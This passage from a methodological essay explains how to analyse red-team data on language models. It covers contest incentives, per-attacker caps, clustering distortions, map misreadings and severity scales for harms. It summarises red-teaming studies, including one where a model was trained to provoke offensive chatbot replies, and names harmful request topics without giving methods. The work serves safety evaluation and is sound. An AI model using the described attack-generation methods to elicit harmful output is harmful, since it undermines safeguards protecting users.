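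The schedule also affected where contestants spent their effort. New behaviours and models appeared in four waves, each lasting about a week. The first three waves had their own prizes, so a break in the current wave could count towards both a weekly prize and the overall one. This gave contestants a reason to drop last week's behaviours and start on the new ones. Behaviours and models added later were also available for less time. Contestants held 13,958 chats with OpenAI's o3, which joined near the end, and 118,905 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama 3.3 70B, which failed most often, had only 76,228. Contestants may have left it sooner because a second success on the same behaviour earned nothing, though differences in how long each model was available could also explain part of the gap.

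These incentives are common. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a weekly contest, gives a flat 10 points per successful break, with extra recognition for speed. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* doesn't penalise failed attempts and uses the success rate only to settle ties. Organisers can change what they reward. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes how DEF CON's second contest made people prove that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output.

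### Five checks on a count

An analyst usually examines a cluster after the exercise is over and can't ask people why they made their attempts, but can still learn a good deal from records of who made each one. Suppose that in the invented cluster A, insults, one person made 2,100 of the 4,200 attempts, a second made 1,050, and 105 others made 10 each.

The first thing to find is the number of distinct attackers. Here it is 107, so no one person produced the whole cluster, though a few attackers could still have produced most of it. The count also depends on reliable identifiers, since one person with three accounts would be counted as three attackers.

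The next step is to look for near-duplicates, which an analyst can do with small changes to a method described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The researchers converted each successful single-message attack into an embedding, looked up its 100 nearest neighbours, and linked two attacks if their cosine similarity was above 0.9. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.) Each set of attacks joined by links became a group. The researchers linked only attacks on different behaviours, because they were looking for tricks that work across behaviours. An analyst looking for padding would drop that condition.

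Someone should read a sample from each group before treating the group as one attempt, because the first attack in a chain of links can be quite unlike the last. The 0.9 threshold may also suit one embedding model better than another. For fill-in templates, searching for the fixed words may work just as well.

If the two busiest people in cluster A each used a single template, and the other 1,050 attempts were all different, the cluster would contain 1,052 distinct attempts and 3,148 repeats.

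The third check is the largest contributor's share of the cluster, here 2,100 of 4,200 attempts, or 50%. Adding the second person's attempts brings the share to 75%. This check takes a minute and is often enough to decide whether the remaining checks are worth doing.

A *capped count* then limits how many attempts each person can contribute. With a cap of 10, the two busiest people count for 10 each and everyone else keeps their 10, so the cluster shrinks from 4,200 to 107 × 10 = 1,070. The result depends on the cap:

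| Cap per person | Capped count of invented cluster A |
|---:|---:|
| None | 4,200 |
| 500 | 2,050 |
| 100 | 1,250 |
| 50 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 1,070 |
| 1 | 107 |

The count stays close to 1,100 or 1,200 for any cap between 10 and 100, so the exact choice hardly matters. A cap below 10 starts to remove the work of ordinary contributors, so a sensible cap is near the amount an ordinary contributor submitted. The analyst should choose the cap before seeing how it changes the ranking, and apply the same cap to every cluster.

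For a fair comparison, the cap should apply to every cluster. If nobody made more than 10 attempts in any of the other invented clusters, their counts would stay the same and A would fall from first place to fourth, behind cheating, misinformation and personal data.

The last check condenses the whole distribution into one figure, the *effective number of attackers*. If *s* is one person's share of the cluster, then:

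effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of *s*² over all attackers)

For cluster A, the shares are 0.5, 0.25, and 105 shares of about 0.0024:

1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.25² + 105 × 0.0024²) ≈ 1 ÷ 0.313 ≈ 3.2

The sum in the brackets is the chance that two attempts, each drawn at random from the full cluster, come from the same person. Here that chance is about 31%, roughly what it would be if three people had each made a third of the attempts. If all 107 people had made the same number of attempts, the effective number would have been 107.

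The same formula gives a rough upper limit for the whole of the 2022 data. If 50 workers made 80% of the attempts and 274 made the rest, the effective number is highest when the attempts are spread evenly within each group, which gives about 77. The real figure must be lower, because workers within each group didn't all make the same number of attempts. So although 324 workers took part, authorship was no more varied than if about 77 people had made equal numbers of attempts, and a single cluster could be much more concentrated.

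### How to read the checks together

A cluster with a low effective number can still be informative. In cluster A, 105 people besides the two busiest tried to get insults out of the system, which suggests that the idea comes easily to people. But the checks show that the idea was less popular than the count of 4,200 implies.

Merging near-duplicates and capping the number of requests counted per person give different results when many people make the same request. If 500 people each ask once for a methamphetamine recipe in nearly the same words, a cap of 10 per person leaves all 500, while merging leaves one. Merging is the better choice for counting how many different weaknesses people tested. The capped count is more useful as a hint about exposure, because a request that has spread widely among red teamers may have spread among other users too. It is poor evidence of exposure, however,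 if the organisers suggested the request on a handout.

Caps can also exclude skilled work, because the most prolific person may be the most skilled. If the five leaders of the 2025 contest did break all 44 behaviours on 21 models, they each contributed 21 successes per behaviour, all against different models. A cap of 10 would exclude more than half of that work, even though it contains no repeats like those from the insult template. It would also exclude most of the attempts by a worker who needed 52 tries to find a weakness in a robust system. Checking for near-duplicates first helps to distinguish this kind of persistence from padding. A cap should affect only the count, and the attempts above it should stay in the data because one of them may be the most important.

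All of these checks except the search for near-duplicates require knowing who made each attempt. If a data set doesn't identify its contributors, even by a code number, anyone who reuses it can't run the other four checks and has no good way to find out whether two people or two hundred produced its largest cluster. People who publish red-team data can avoid this by keeping an anonymous code for each contributor. Even a complete set of codes won't explain every large cluster, because the grouping algorithm also affects cluster size.

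A cap can lower a count that is too high, which makes other clusters relatively larger, but it can't add attempts on topics that nobody chose. Merging duplicates and giving some contributors more weight than others have the same limit. Capping the 2022 data would have reduced the number of insults but added no requests for malicious code. A cap of 10 would also leave the eight attempts in invented cluster F, mass-casualty weapons, unchanged. Whether eight was enough depends on who made them and how hard they tried.

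Collecting more data in the same way may not help either. The DEF CON organisers describe large-scale collection as useful for finding systemic harms, which they contrast with "low-likelihood" ones. Another 2,000 contestants with the same 21 tasks would have added thousands of conversations about credit cards and arithmetic, and probably very few about anything outside those tasks.

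## Checking how the clustering method changed the sizes

Each of the six invented clusters matches exactly one hazard, but an algorithm might not divide the attempts that way. On the same 10,000 attempts, one method might split insults into three clusters of 1,400 each, and another might produce no weapons cluster.

### How k-means evens out sizes

K-means is a widely used clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the attempts, often at random. It assigns each attempt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its attempts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Every attempt, however odd, ends up in a cluster.

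The aim is to make the total squared distance between attempts and their centres small. Giving two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ attempts a centre each, instead of one between them, lowers that total by:

reduction = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × *d*²

Suppose the eight attempts in invented cluster F, mass-casualty weapons, are worded much like the 2,600 in B, cheating and petty fraud, because both contain questions about how to do something illegal without getting caught. Separating F from B lowers the total by about 8 × *d*², where *d* is the distance between the two groups' average positions. Splitting the 4,200 insults into equal halves lowers it by 1,050 times the squared distance between the halves' average positions. If there is one centre to spare, splitting the insults lowers the total more unless F is more than 11 times as far from B as the two halves are from each other.

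Xiong, Wu and Chen showed in *K-means clustering versus validation measures* (2006) that k-means tends to produce clusters of fairly uniform size. They measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. In an example from *Adapting the Right Measures for K-means Clustering* (Wu, Xiong and Chen, 2009), the true groups in a sports data set had a coefficient of 1.02, but the seven k-means clusters had one of 0.42. They warn that the distortion can be serious when the true groups' coefficient is above 0.85. The six invented clusters have a coefficient of 0.96.

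A clustering can distort the sizes of classes and still do well on common quality scores. Wu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 50 documents in classes of 30, 10, 6, 2 and 2. One clustering splits the largest class into three clusters of 10 and merges the three smallest classes. Another makes a few mistakes but gives every class its own recognisable cluster. Purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common class in their cluster, is 92% for the first and 90% for the second, so the clustering that loses both of the smallest classes scores higher. They recommend the normalised van Dongen criterion, which also penalises scattering a class over several clusters.

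*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an early red-teaming study, used k-means to look for patterns in a chatbot's failures. A language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher model, and a classifier judged that 18,444 of them drew offensive replies. The researchers represented each of these questions by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order, and sorted them into 100 clusters averaging about 184 questions each. One cluster contained questions such as what the chatbot would do if it could become invisible. The researchers used the clusters to suggest repairs, such as training examples in which a speaker rejects the premise of a question.

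Perez and colleagues also trained a question-writing model to provoke offensive replies as often as possible, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". If they had sorted those questions into 100 clusters too, k-means would probably have split this theme across dozens of clusters, and a chart of cluster sizes would not have shown how dominant it was. They advise examining both large and small groups of failures, since a failure that is rare among generated questions may be more common in real use.

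### The noise class

HDBSCAN is a density-based algorithm that looks for crowded regions separated by sparser ones. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. According to scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm*, the default minimum is 5, people generally raise it as needed, and the algorithm leaves smaller groups as "noise".

With a minimum cluster size of 15, F's eight attempts can't form a cluster, however similar they are. HDBSCAN in effect raises a density threshold step by step, which breaks large groups into smaller ones. According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, which documents a Python version of the algorithm, a fragment smaller than the minimum counts as points "falling out" of a cluster, not as a new cluster. If the eight attempts fall out before B has separated from the other groups, they become noise. If they are still attached when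 B forms, and B is one of the final clusters, they get B's label and count as cheating and petty fraud.

With a minimum cluster size of 5, F could form its own cluster, but it might not. *HDBSCAN*, an online guide to the method, explains that the algorithm discards smaller clusters in favour of the larger one they split from if the larger one is more stable. Even E (encouraging self-harm), with 112 attempts, could be absorbed into a larger cluster this way.

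Large groups can become noise too. In the hdbscan documentation's example with images of handwritten digits, raising the minimum cluster size from 15 to 30 merged some clusters, and raising it to 60 left only two, with most of the images classed as noise. Some of the groups that vanished probably had more than 60 members. They vanished because a second setting, *min_samples*, which controls how dense a region must be, matches the minimum cluster size unless the analyst sets it separately. Fixing *min_samples* at 15 brought back most of the original clusters. An analyst who raises the minimum cluster size to tidy up a chart may therefore discard large groups as well as small ones.

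### Clustering by success as well as wording

*Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of finding "vulnerable regions", or groups of similar questions that draw harmful answers. Some of the questions came from Anthropic's 2022 collection, and a scoring model rated how harmless each answer was.

- **Cluster, then filter.** They ran HDBSCAN on all the questions and kept the clusters with the worst median score. This can miss a pocket of successful attacks inside a larger cluster.
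- **Filter, then cluster.** They removed the unsuccessful attacks first. This can make a region look vulnerable when most attacks there fail.
- **Combine the two distances.** They added a penalty for harmless answers to the distance between questions, so that successful attacks were relatively closer together.
- **Merge only similar scores.** They joined neighbouring groups step by step, but only if the answers had similar scores, and treated groups of fewer than 10 as outliers.

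The clustering method changed the sizes considerably. For the Falcon model, the five most harmful clusters averaged 43 questions under the first method, 10 under the second, 7 under the third and 18 under the fourth. Kour and colleagues prefer the fourth, which found the most harmful clusters for four of the five models. It has this advantage partly because it uses the harmlessness scores to form its clusters. The fourth method would also drop F, which has only eight attempts.

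Filtering first works even worse on the invented data. Only 11 of E's attempts and 1 of F's succeeded, so neither of the two riskiest hazards could form a cluster with a minimum cluster size of 15.

Prompts with similar wording can differ in severity. One cluster that Kour and colleagues found has the automatically generated title "How can I steal without getting caught?" It includes both a question about using stolen credit cards and a request for pranks to make a colleague look foolish.

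### Why area on a map is misleading

Analysts often first see their clusters as patches on a two-dimensional map, like the one of Anthropic's transcripts from 2022. They usually draw these maps with UMAP or a similar algorithm, t-SNE. The area of a patch isn't a reliable guide to how many attempts it contains, let alone how large a problem it represents.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, mapped two groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. By design, t-SNE expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones. The drawn sizes can also misrepresent how many points each group contains. When they mapped three groups of 50 points each, t-SNE drew one much smaller than the other two at one setting of *perplexity*, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. At a very low perplexity,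 500 random points with no real groups appeared as distinct clumps.

People still misread these maps despite published warnings. Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026) and found that researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP to compare cluster densities or the distances between clusters, which neither algorithm represents well. Three of the 12 practitioners they interviewed chose UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to criticise an alternative.

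The gaps between patches can be misleading too. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that adding the same constant to every squared distance in the original data leaves the t-SNE map unchanged. Small differences between nearly equal distances can therefore become wide gaps on the map. In one example, 100 points form two clear clusters on the map. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are and has a maximum of 1, was 0.918 on the map but 0.006 in the original data.

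Researchers disagree about whether these maps can reveal outliers, such as rare attempts, as isolated dots. Jeon and colleagues rate both algorithms as suitable for finding outliers, citing a user study in which people did better with them than with the alternatives. Bergam and colleagues conclude the opposite about t-SNE. They prove that its maps can't show how extreme a very distant point is, because the algorithm gives even an isolated point some neighbours and draws it near them. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while principal component analysis, an older method that preserves large distances better, mostly kept them apart.

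Searching for rare severe attempts is similar enough to the fraud example that an analyst shouldn't rely on a t-SNE map to find them. Bergam and colleagues did not test UMAP in the same way. But no map can reveal a severe attempt that is worded like a mild one, because the two are close together in the original data.

These distortions can also affect the counts if the analyst clusters the flattened points instead of the original vectors, as Weidinger and colleagues did.

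### Four checks on the clustering

The first check is to vary the settings. For k-means, this means trying several values of *k* and several random seeds, which determine the starting positions of the centres. For HDBSCAN, the analyst could try minimum sizes of 5, 15 and 30 while keeping *min_samples* fixed. A second embedding model is also worth trying, since Kour and colleagues warn that a different one may give different results.

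Next, the analyst records which clusters survive from run to run. A simple measure of overlap is:

overlap = attempts in both clusters ÷ attempts in either cluster

If one run puts all 4,200 invented insults in one cluster and another splits them into three clusters of 1,400, the best overlap is 1,400 ÷ 4,200, or 0.33. Each of the three is smaller than B and C, so insults would no longer rank first in the second run's chart, although the attempts haven't changed. The analyst should report both results. A cluster that appears in every run is stable but not necessarily important, and a hazard that every run merges into another cluster won't appear in this record.

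The third check is to read the noise class, in full if possible. Suppose it contains 600 attempts, including all eight from F. A random sample of 100 would miss all eight about 23% of the time, and reducing that to below 5% would require a sample of nearly 190. If the noise class contained only one of the eight, a sample of 100 would miss it 83% of the time. Reading all 600 at two minutes each would take 20 hours, which is a modest amount of time for a large exercise.

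Reading the noise can't recover attempts that a large cluster has absorbed. For those, the analyst compares cluster membership with severity flags that reviewers set before the clustering, so that a cluster's name couldn't influence them. The results for F might look like this:

| Invented run | Where the eight flagged attempts went |
|---|---|
| K-means, 6 clusters | 8 in cheating and petty fraud |
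| HDBSCAN, minimum size 15 | 5 in noise, 3 in cheating and petty fraud |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 5 | 6 in a cluster of their own, 2 in noise |

In the k-means run, the flagged attempts make up 0.3% of a cluster of 2,608, too few to have much effect on its median severity or its name. The analyst should list them separately with their own count, whichever cluster the algorithm put them in.

Flags can miss things too, so someone should also read examples from the large clusters. Kour and colleagues chose questions to help name each cluster by starting with the most central one and repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. Reading attempts in that order makes unusual ones more likely to turn up early. If a reader finds a grave attempt that nobody flagged, whether in a large cluster or in the noise, the next step is to search the whole data set for others like it.

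## Rating the severity of what was attempted

Analysts have to rate attempts before they can flag the severe ones, and a rating means little until they decide what it describes. A 4 could describe the text the system produced, the harm the red teamer sought, or the worst credible harm if the system behaved this way in real use.

### Text, aim or worst credible harm

Suppose a red teamer asks a chatbot for a poison to put in a town's water supply, and the chatbot recommends a harmless cooking ingredient. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), the chatbot's reply rates a 1. The red teamer asked for help with mass murder, so the harm sought is a 5. A reasonable rating for the worst credible harm is 4. Few people could poison a whole town even with good advice, but a chatbot that answers such requests might give the next user accurate advice on poisoning a relative.

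Published data sets don't always stick to one of these. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a sibling project to BeaverTails, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released 265,000 question-answer pairs with three levels of severity. They gave the definitions of the levels to the language models that wrote most of the questions and asked for three questions of increasing harm, so the levels applied to the harm sought. Their annotators then graded whole question-answer pairs. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that the safety labels in this data set depend on the answer, so a harmful question with a harmless answer counts as safe. Some labels flipped when the CourtGuard researchers applied a different rubric, mostly where an answer neutrally stated facts that could still help somebody do harm.

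Ganguli and colleagues used an automated harmlessness scorer to rate the workers' short descriptions of their planned attacks and, separately, the assistant's replies. The descriptions tended to score as less harmful than the worst reply in each conversation. However, they had trained the scorer only on replies, so its scores for descriptions are doubtful.

The worst credible harm is the best of the three for ranking hazards, because the ranking concerns the harm the system might do to people after release, and the text of one reply depends partly on luck. But raters have to imagine something that hasn't happened, and some will imagine more than others. It helps to require each rater to write a sentence on who would be hurt and how. Raters should leave out how often the harm would happen, since likelihood enters the ranking separately. A rating of the text is still worth keeping in its own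 column, because a working recipe needs a faster response than a useless one.

### What makes one harm worse than another

Five dimensions cover most of what a rater needs to consider:

- how many people the harm would reach
- how badly it would hurt each of them
- whether anyone could undo it
- how vulnerable the victims are
- how much the output adds to what a person could already do

Much of the research on such judgements comes from social media, where moderators also have to decide what to deal with first. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people over ten months. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation and policy, and 12 were ordinary users. Each participant sorted 20 kinds of content, such as spam, hate speech and sales of hard drugs, from most to least severe and explained their choices aloud.

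Half of the participants mentioned the number of people affected or the number of attackers. Twenty-two considered harm worse when the victims were vulnerable, and this could matter more than how many people were involved. Most participants thought direct harm to individual children was more severe than coordinated attacks on many adults, so a scale that only counted victims would contradict their judgment. How often a harm occurs made no difference. Participants ranked child exploitation, which is rare on these platforms, far above spam. Illegality also mattered little, which surprised the researchers.

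Thirty-four participants also considered how much choice the victim had, and some of them ranked drug sales or the promotion of self-harm lower because the person harmed had chosen to take part. This reasoning is harder to defend for AI systems, because when a chatbot encourages someone in despair, the encouragement may help produce that choice. Scheuerman and colleagues studied the reasons behind people's rankings, so they give no figures for how much worse one kind of content is than another.

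To judge whether a harm can be undone, Ji and colleagues ask who would have to respond to it. In their scheme, people recover from minor harm by themselves, moderate harm needs professionals or the government, and severe harm needs national or international resources.

The last dimension, how much an answer adds to what the user could already find, matters more for AI than for social media. A post mostly harms the people who see it or the people it targets, while a chatbot's answer often does harm through what the user does next. If the same instructions are easy to find with a search engine, the answer adds little. Judging how much an answer adds usually requires knowledge of the subject.

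### Why a 5 is not five times a 1

The levels from 1 to 5 form an *ordinal scale*, meaning the numbers only give an order. Relabelling them A to E, or 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, would lose no information. On a *ratio scale*, such as weight or money, zero means none and twice the number means twice as much. The harm units in the invented data set form a ratio scale, because one success in F does a million times the harm of one insult.

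*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The study surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content, with each person rating a random half. Participants stated how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any amount. They also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

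American participants rated images of child exploitation as the most severe content and clickbait as the least severe on both measures. Their average ratings on the five-point scale were 4.68 and 2.48, a ratio of 1.9. On the monetary measure, the ratio was almost 15. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the five-point scale understated the difference because participants couldn't choose anything above "extremely upsetting". Participants also answered a different question for each measure, which could explain part of the gap between the ratios.

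Even the figure of 15 isn't a true ratio, because the researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. They did this to compare people who think in different currencies and amounts. If someone would fine three offenders $1,000, $2,000 and $10,000, the rescaled fines are 0, about 61,000 and 550,000. The third fine was five times the second before rescaling and is nine times the second afterward.

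The rescaling does preserve the relative size of the gaps between one person's answers, so the general pattern is more trustworthy. In all eight countries, the gaps widened towards the severe end, and an exponential curve fitted well:

severity = *A* × e^(*k* × rank)

Here rank 1 is the mildest content and rank 66 the worst, and *A* and *k* are constants for each country. For the United States, *k* was 0.029, so each step up the ranking adds about 3%. Over 65 steps, the curve implies a factor of about 6.6 between the extremes, less than half the observed factor of 15.

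### A five-level scale with anchors

An anchor is a concrete example that defines a severity level. Ji and colleagues wrote anchors for almost every combination of their 19 categories of harm and three levels. Under privacy, accidentally giving away a friend's contact details is minor, disclosing someone's health records is moderate, and leaking millions of records is severe. The scale has no severe level for copyright and no minor level for human trafficking, so raters can't choose a level that doesn't apply.

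The three severity levels used by Ji and colleagues are too few for ranking red-team hazards. They reserve "severe" for harm to groups, so a suicide counts as moderate, the same level as hacking a small company's servers. The descriptions that define each level also reflect their writers' values. Under national security, organising a region's independence is rated severe, alongside terrorist attacks on national leaders, and raters in many countries would object to treating independence campaigns that way.

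The draft scale below has separate levels for a limited financial loss, the death of one person, and a mass-casualty event. Each level describes the worst credible harm.

| Level | Worst credible harm | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Brief upset or inconvenience that passes without help | The system insults a user |
| 2. Limited | A loss that one or a few people can make good themselves | The system writes a false complaint that gets $50 out of a shop |
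| 3. Serious | Lasting damage that takes professional or legal help to repair | The system helps a caller trick a pensioner out of her savings |
| 4. Grave | Death or permanent injury of one or a few people, or sexual abuse of a child | The system encourages a suicidal user to go ahead |
| 5. Catastrophic | Deaths on a large scale, or damage that a country couldn't repair alone | The system supplies a step that a capable user was missing for a mass-casualty weapon |

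When an attempt falls between two levels, vulnerable victims are a reason to choose the higher one. A rater may choose the lower one if the system could add little to what the user already had, but only after someone with the relevant expertise has checked that this is true.

On this scale, typical attempts in the invented clusters would rate 1 for A (insults), 2 for B (cheating and petty fraud), 3 for C (misinformation) and D (personal data), 4 for E (encouraging self-harm) and 5 for F (mass-casualty weapons). In the harm units given to these clusters, level 2 is three times as harmful as level 1, while level 5 is a thousand times as harmful as level 4. Multiplying these levels by frequency would treat help with a weapon as only five times as bad as an insult.

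### Who should rate

Raters often disagree even about simpler questions than severity. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge whether attacks had worked, they measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Among the original attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 for ratings from 0 to 4, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Leaving out the attacker raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55. These figures measure agreement on the *success* of the attacks, and agreement on severity could be better or worse.

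Kappa is especially useful for severity because severe attempts are rare, which inflates raw agreement. Suppose two raters each read the same 1,000 attempts and mark 10 as severe, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 990 attempts, or 99%, but they would agree on about 98% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.49. Reporting only the 99% would hide that each rater missed half of the attempts the other marked as severe.

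Ganguli and colleagues tried to measure something closer to severity. They asked workers how harmful the assistant's replies were and how easily someone could act on them, but saw no clear signal in the answers and didn't report them. One possible reason is that the workers didn't know enough about weapons or chemistry to judge instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, a concern the researchers raised. They suggested bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers mark attacks that need an expert to evaluate.

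The annotation for *What Counts as Attack Success?* was also limited by the annotators' expertise. An annotator with programming experience could judge whether a piece of code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Non-experts can overrate alarming instructions that would fail, or underrate a dull paragraph because they miss one accurate detail in it.

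Besides technical knowledge, raters' professional and personal experience can affect how severe they consider a harm. Scheuerman and colleagues found that industry experts, on average, rated the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders as more severe than ordinary users did. They suggest that the experts may have seen the effects of such content, and that some groups may be poorly suited to rating some harms. A former deputy sheriff, who associated pornography with violence, was the only participant to rank it as the most severe of the 20 kinds of content. On a panel of two or three, one such rater could shift the severity rating of a whole category.

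Severity ratings can also depend on the rater's nationality. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, countries' rankings of depictions of self-injury differed by up to 45 places out of 66, as did their rankings of the sexualisation of minors. For 18 kinds of content, the largest gap between countries was at least 33 places. Countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest content and least about the middle.

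Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Each kind of content received only about 100 ratings per country, and content near the middle of the ranking had similar scores, so small errors could move it several places. Content at the top or bottom can also move in only one direction. Still, the pattern suggests that raters from different countries may well agree on which attempts belong at the extremes, so analysts should focus on having the attempts in the middle rated by people from the places where the system will be used.

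Two people can rate every attempt independently, without seeing its cluster or the cluster's size. An expert then rates any attempt whose severity depends on whether the advice would work. If the two general raters differ by one level, the analyst can record both ratings. Averaging would not resolve a larger difference, since a 1 and a 5 would give a 3 that neither rater believes. Such a difference usually means that they imagined different victims or different consequences, and the sentence each of them wrote about who would be hurt should show which.

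### Automated ratings

Two people can't easily read 10,000 attempts, so many analysts will want a model to do the first pass. Ji and colleagues trained one on their own severity labels. It was 93% accurate at separating safe from unsafe pairs and 85% accurate when it also had to give the severity level. It did worse on the severe level. It found 64% of the pairs that annotators had labelled severe, and 71% of the pairs it called severe had that label. If it did equally well on the eight invented weapons attempts, it would miss about three and, assuming its errors are independent, would find all eight only about 3% of the time.

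Automated judges also disagree about whether an output is harmful at all. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, researchers applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two of Meta's older Llama models. The evaluators were a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four prompts for GPT-4o. One of the researchers had labelled the responses by hand, and the evaluators' agreement with those labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81.

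The overall figures don't show that the eight evaluators disagreed on most of the responses that the human annotator considered successful attacks. All eight rejected 918 responses, all eight accepted 10, and they split on the other 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 successful attacks.

Some of the disagreement came from different definitions. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were responses to requests for misinformation. Other disagreements were errors, such as the same tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Results also depended on the cutoff. One GPT-4o prompt scored responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

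The choice of evaluator can reverse a conclusion. According to one classifier, Llama 2 was more vulnerable than Llama 3, though the difference could have been due to chance. According to the moderation tool, Llama 3 was more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the two, but they came from a single annotator and could be wrong. The evaluators also only had to judge whether something was harmful, which is easier than grading its severity.

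An automated scorer can also underrate an entire category of harm. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) studied the harmlessness scores that accompany Anthropic's 2022 data. They used a clustering tool to sort the attempts into topics, then matched the topics to broad types of risk. Among successful attacks, the scorer rated information hazards, such as revealing private or safety-critical information, as less harmful than malicious uses or hateful content.

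They had only 309 successful information hazard attacks, compared with 3,498 for malicious uses and 2,128 for hateful content, so the average for information hazards is less certain. They also trained two models to imitate the scorer, applied them to 667 prompts from another data set, and got the same result. Since both models learned from the original scores, this shows that the pattern carries over to new prompts but isn't independent evidence of how harmful the prompts are.

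The scorer's training may explain the pattern. Workers had only compared replies at the same point in one conversation, never an address in one conversation with a slur in another, so the scorer was never directly trained to rank the two. An address also looks harmless as text, even though a stalker could use it to hurt someone.

The low scores may even have been accurate for some of the replies. Ganguli and colleagues checked some of the addresses the assistant had produced, and they appeared to be invented. A false address does little harm, but a system that gives out addresses on request could give out a real one once it has access to better information. A reply can therefore merit a low score for its text and a high rating for the worst credible harm. An analyst who uses an automated scorer should have people rate a sample from every type of harm, including the types it scores as mild,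 and compare their ratings with the scorer's for each type.

### Why a cluster's average misleads

Once every attempt has a rating, it is tempting to give each cluster its average. Take a cluster of 2,600 attempts rated on a ten-point scale, of which 2,595 are rated 4 and five are rated 10:

(2,595 × 4 + 5 × 10) ÷ 2,600 ≈ 4.01

A cluster with no attempt above 4 would average 4.00. The two clusters have the same median, 4, and the same average when rounded to one decimal place, although one contains five attempts at the top of the scale.

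Averages also depend on the numbers assigned to the levels, but an ordinal scale fixes only their order. On a five-level scale, a cluster with two attempts rated 3 has the same average as a cluster with one rated 1 and one rated 5. If the analyst relabelled the top level from 5 to 100, the order would stay the same, but the averages would be 3 and 50.5. The analyst should instead report the maximum and the number of attempts at each level, which avoid this problem. For the cluster of 2,600, the entry would give a maximum of 10, with five attempts at 10 and 2,595 at 4.

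Ganguli and colleagues faced this choice on a smaller scale when they reduced the scores for several replies in a conversation to one. They used the worst reply's score, and found that using the average made no significant difference to their results. But their conversations were mostly short, so a bad reply was averaged with only a few others, while a cluster can have thousands of members.

The maximum tends to rise with cluster size. If a rater mistakenly gives the top rating to one attempt in a thousand, a cluster of 2,600 mild attempts has about a 93% chance of containing at least one false top rating, while a cluster of eight has less than a 1% chance. Ranking clusters by an unchecked maximum would therefore restore some of the advantage that large clusters have in a ranking by count. A second rater who knows the subject should check every top rating before it goes into the report, because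 two people who know no chemistry can easily make the same mistake about a recipe.

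## Combining severity with frequency in a ranking

The obvious way to rank clusters is to multiply each cluster's count by its severity. The resulting order depends mostly on whichever quantity varies more across clusters, even though doubling either one doubles the score. In red-team data, that quantity is likely to be the count.

### A list of dangerous software weaknesses

Software security has a well-documented example. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. MITRE's *2019 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2019) drew on about 25,000 public vulnerability records from 2017 and 2018. Each record describes a flaw in a product, and most also include the type of weakness behind it and the flaw's CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could exploit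 the flaw and how much damage would follow.

MITRE scored each weakness like this:

frequency = (count − smallest count) ÷ (largest count − smallest count)

severity = (mean score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

danger = frequency × severity × 100

The count is the number of records for a weakness, and the lowest and highest scores come from individual records. Both factors lie between 0 and 1.

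Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant a script in a web page that other people open, came second in MITRE's 2019 ranking. It had 3,430 records and a mean severity score of 5.8, the lowest in the top 25. SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands to a database through an input field, had the highest mean, 9.1, but came sixth because it had only 977 records. The weakness with the second-highest mean, 8.9, had 177 records and came 23rd. Of the 40 weaknesses for which MITRE published figures, the 25 ranked most dangerous included 24 of the 25 most frequent.

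Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020), in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, examined the formula more systematically by applying it to 17,308 vulnerabilities published for 2019, which involved 124 weaknesses. The 20 weaknesses it ranked as most dangerous were also the 20 most frequent, and they included only one of the 10 most severe.

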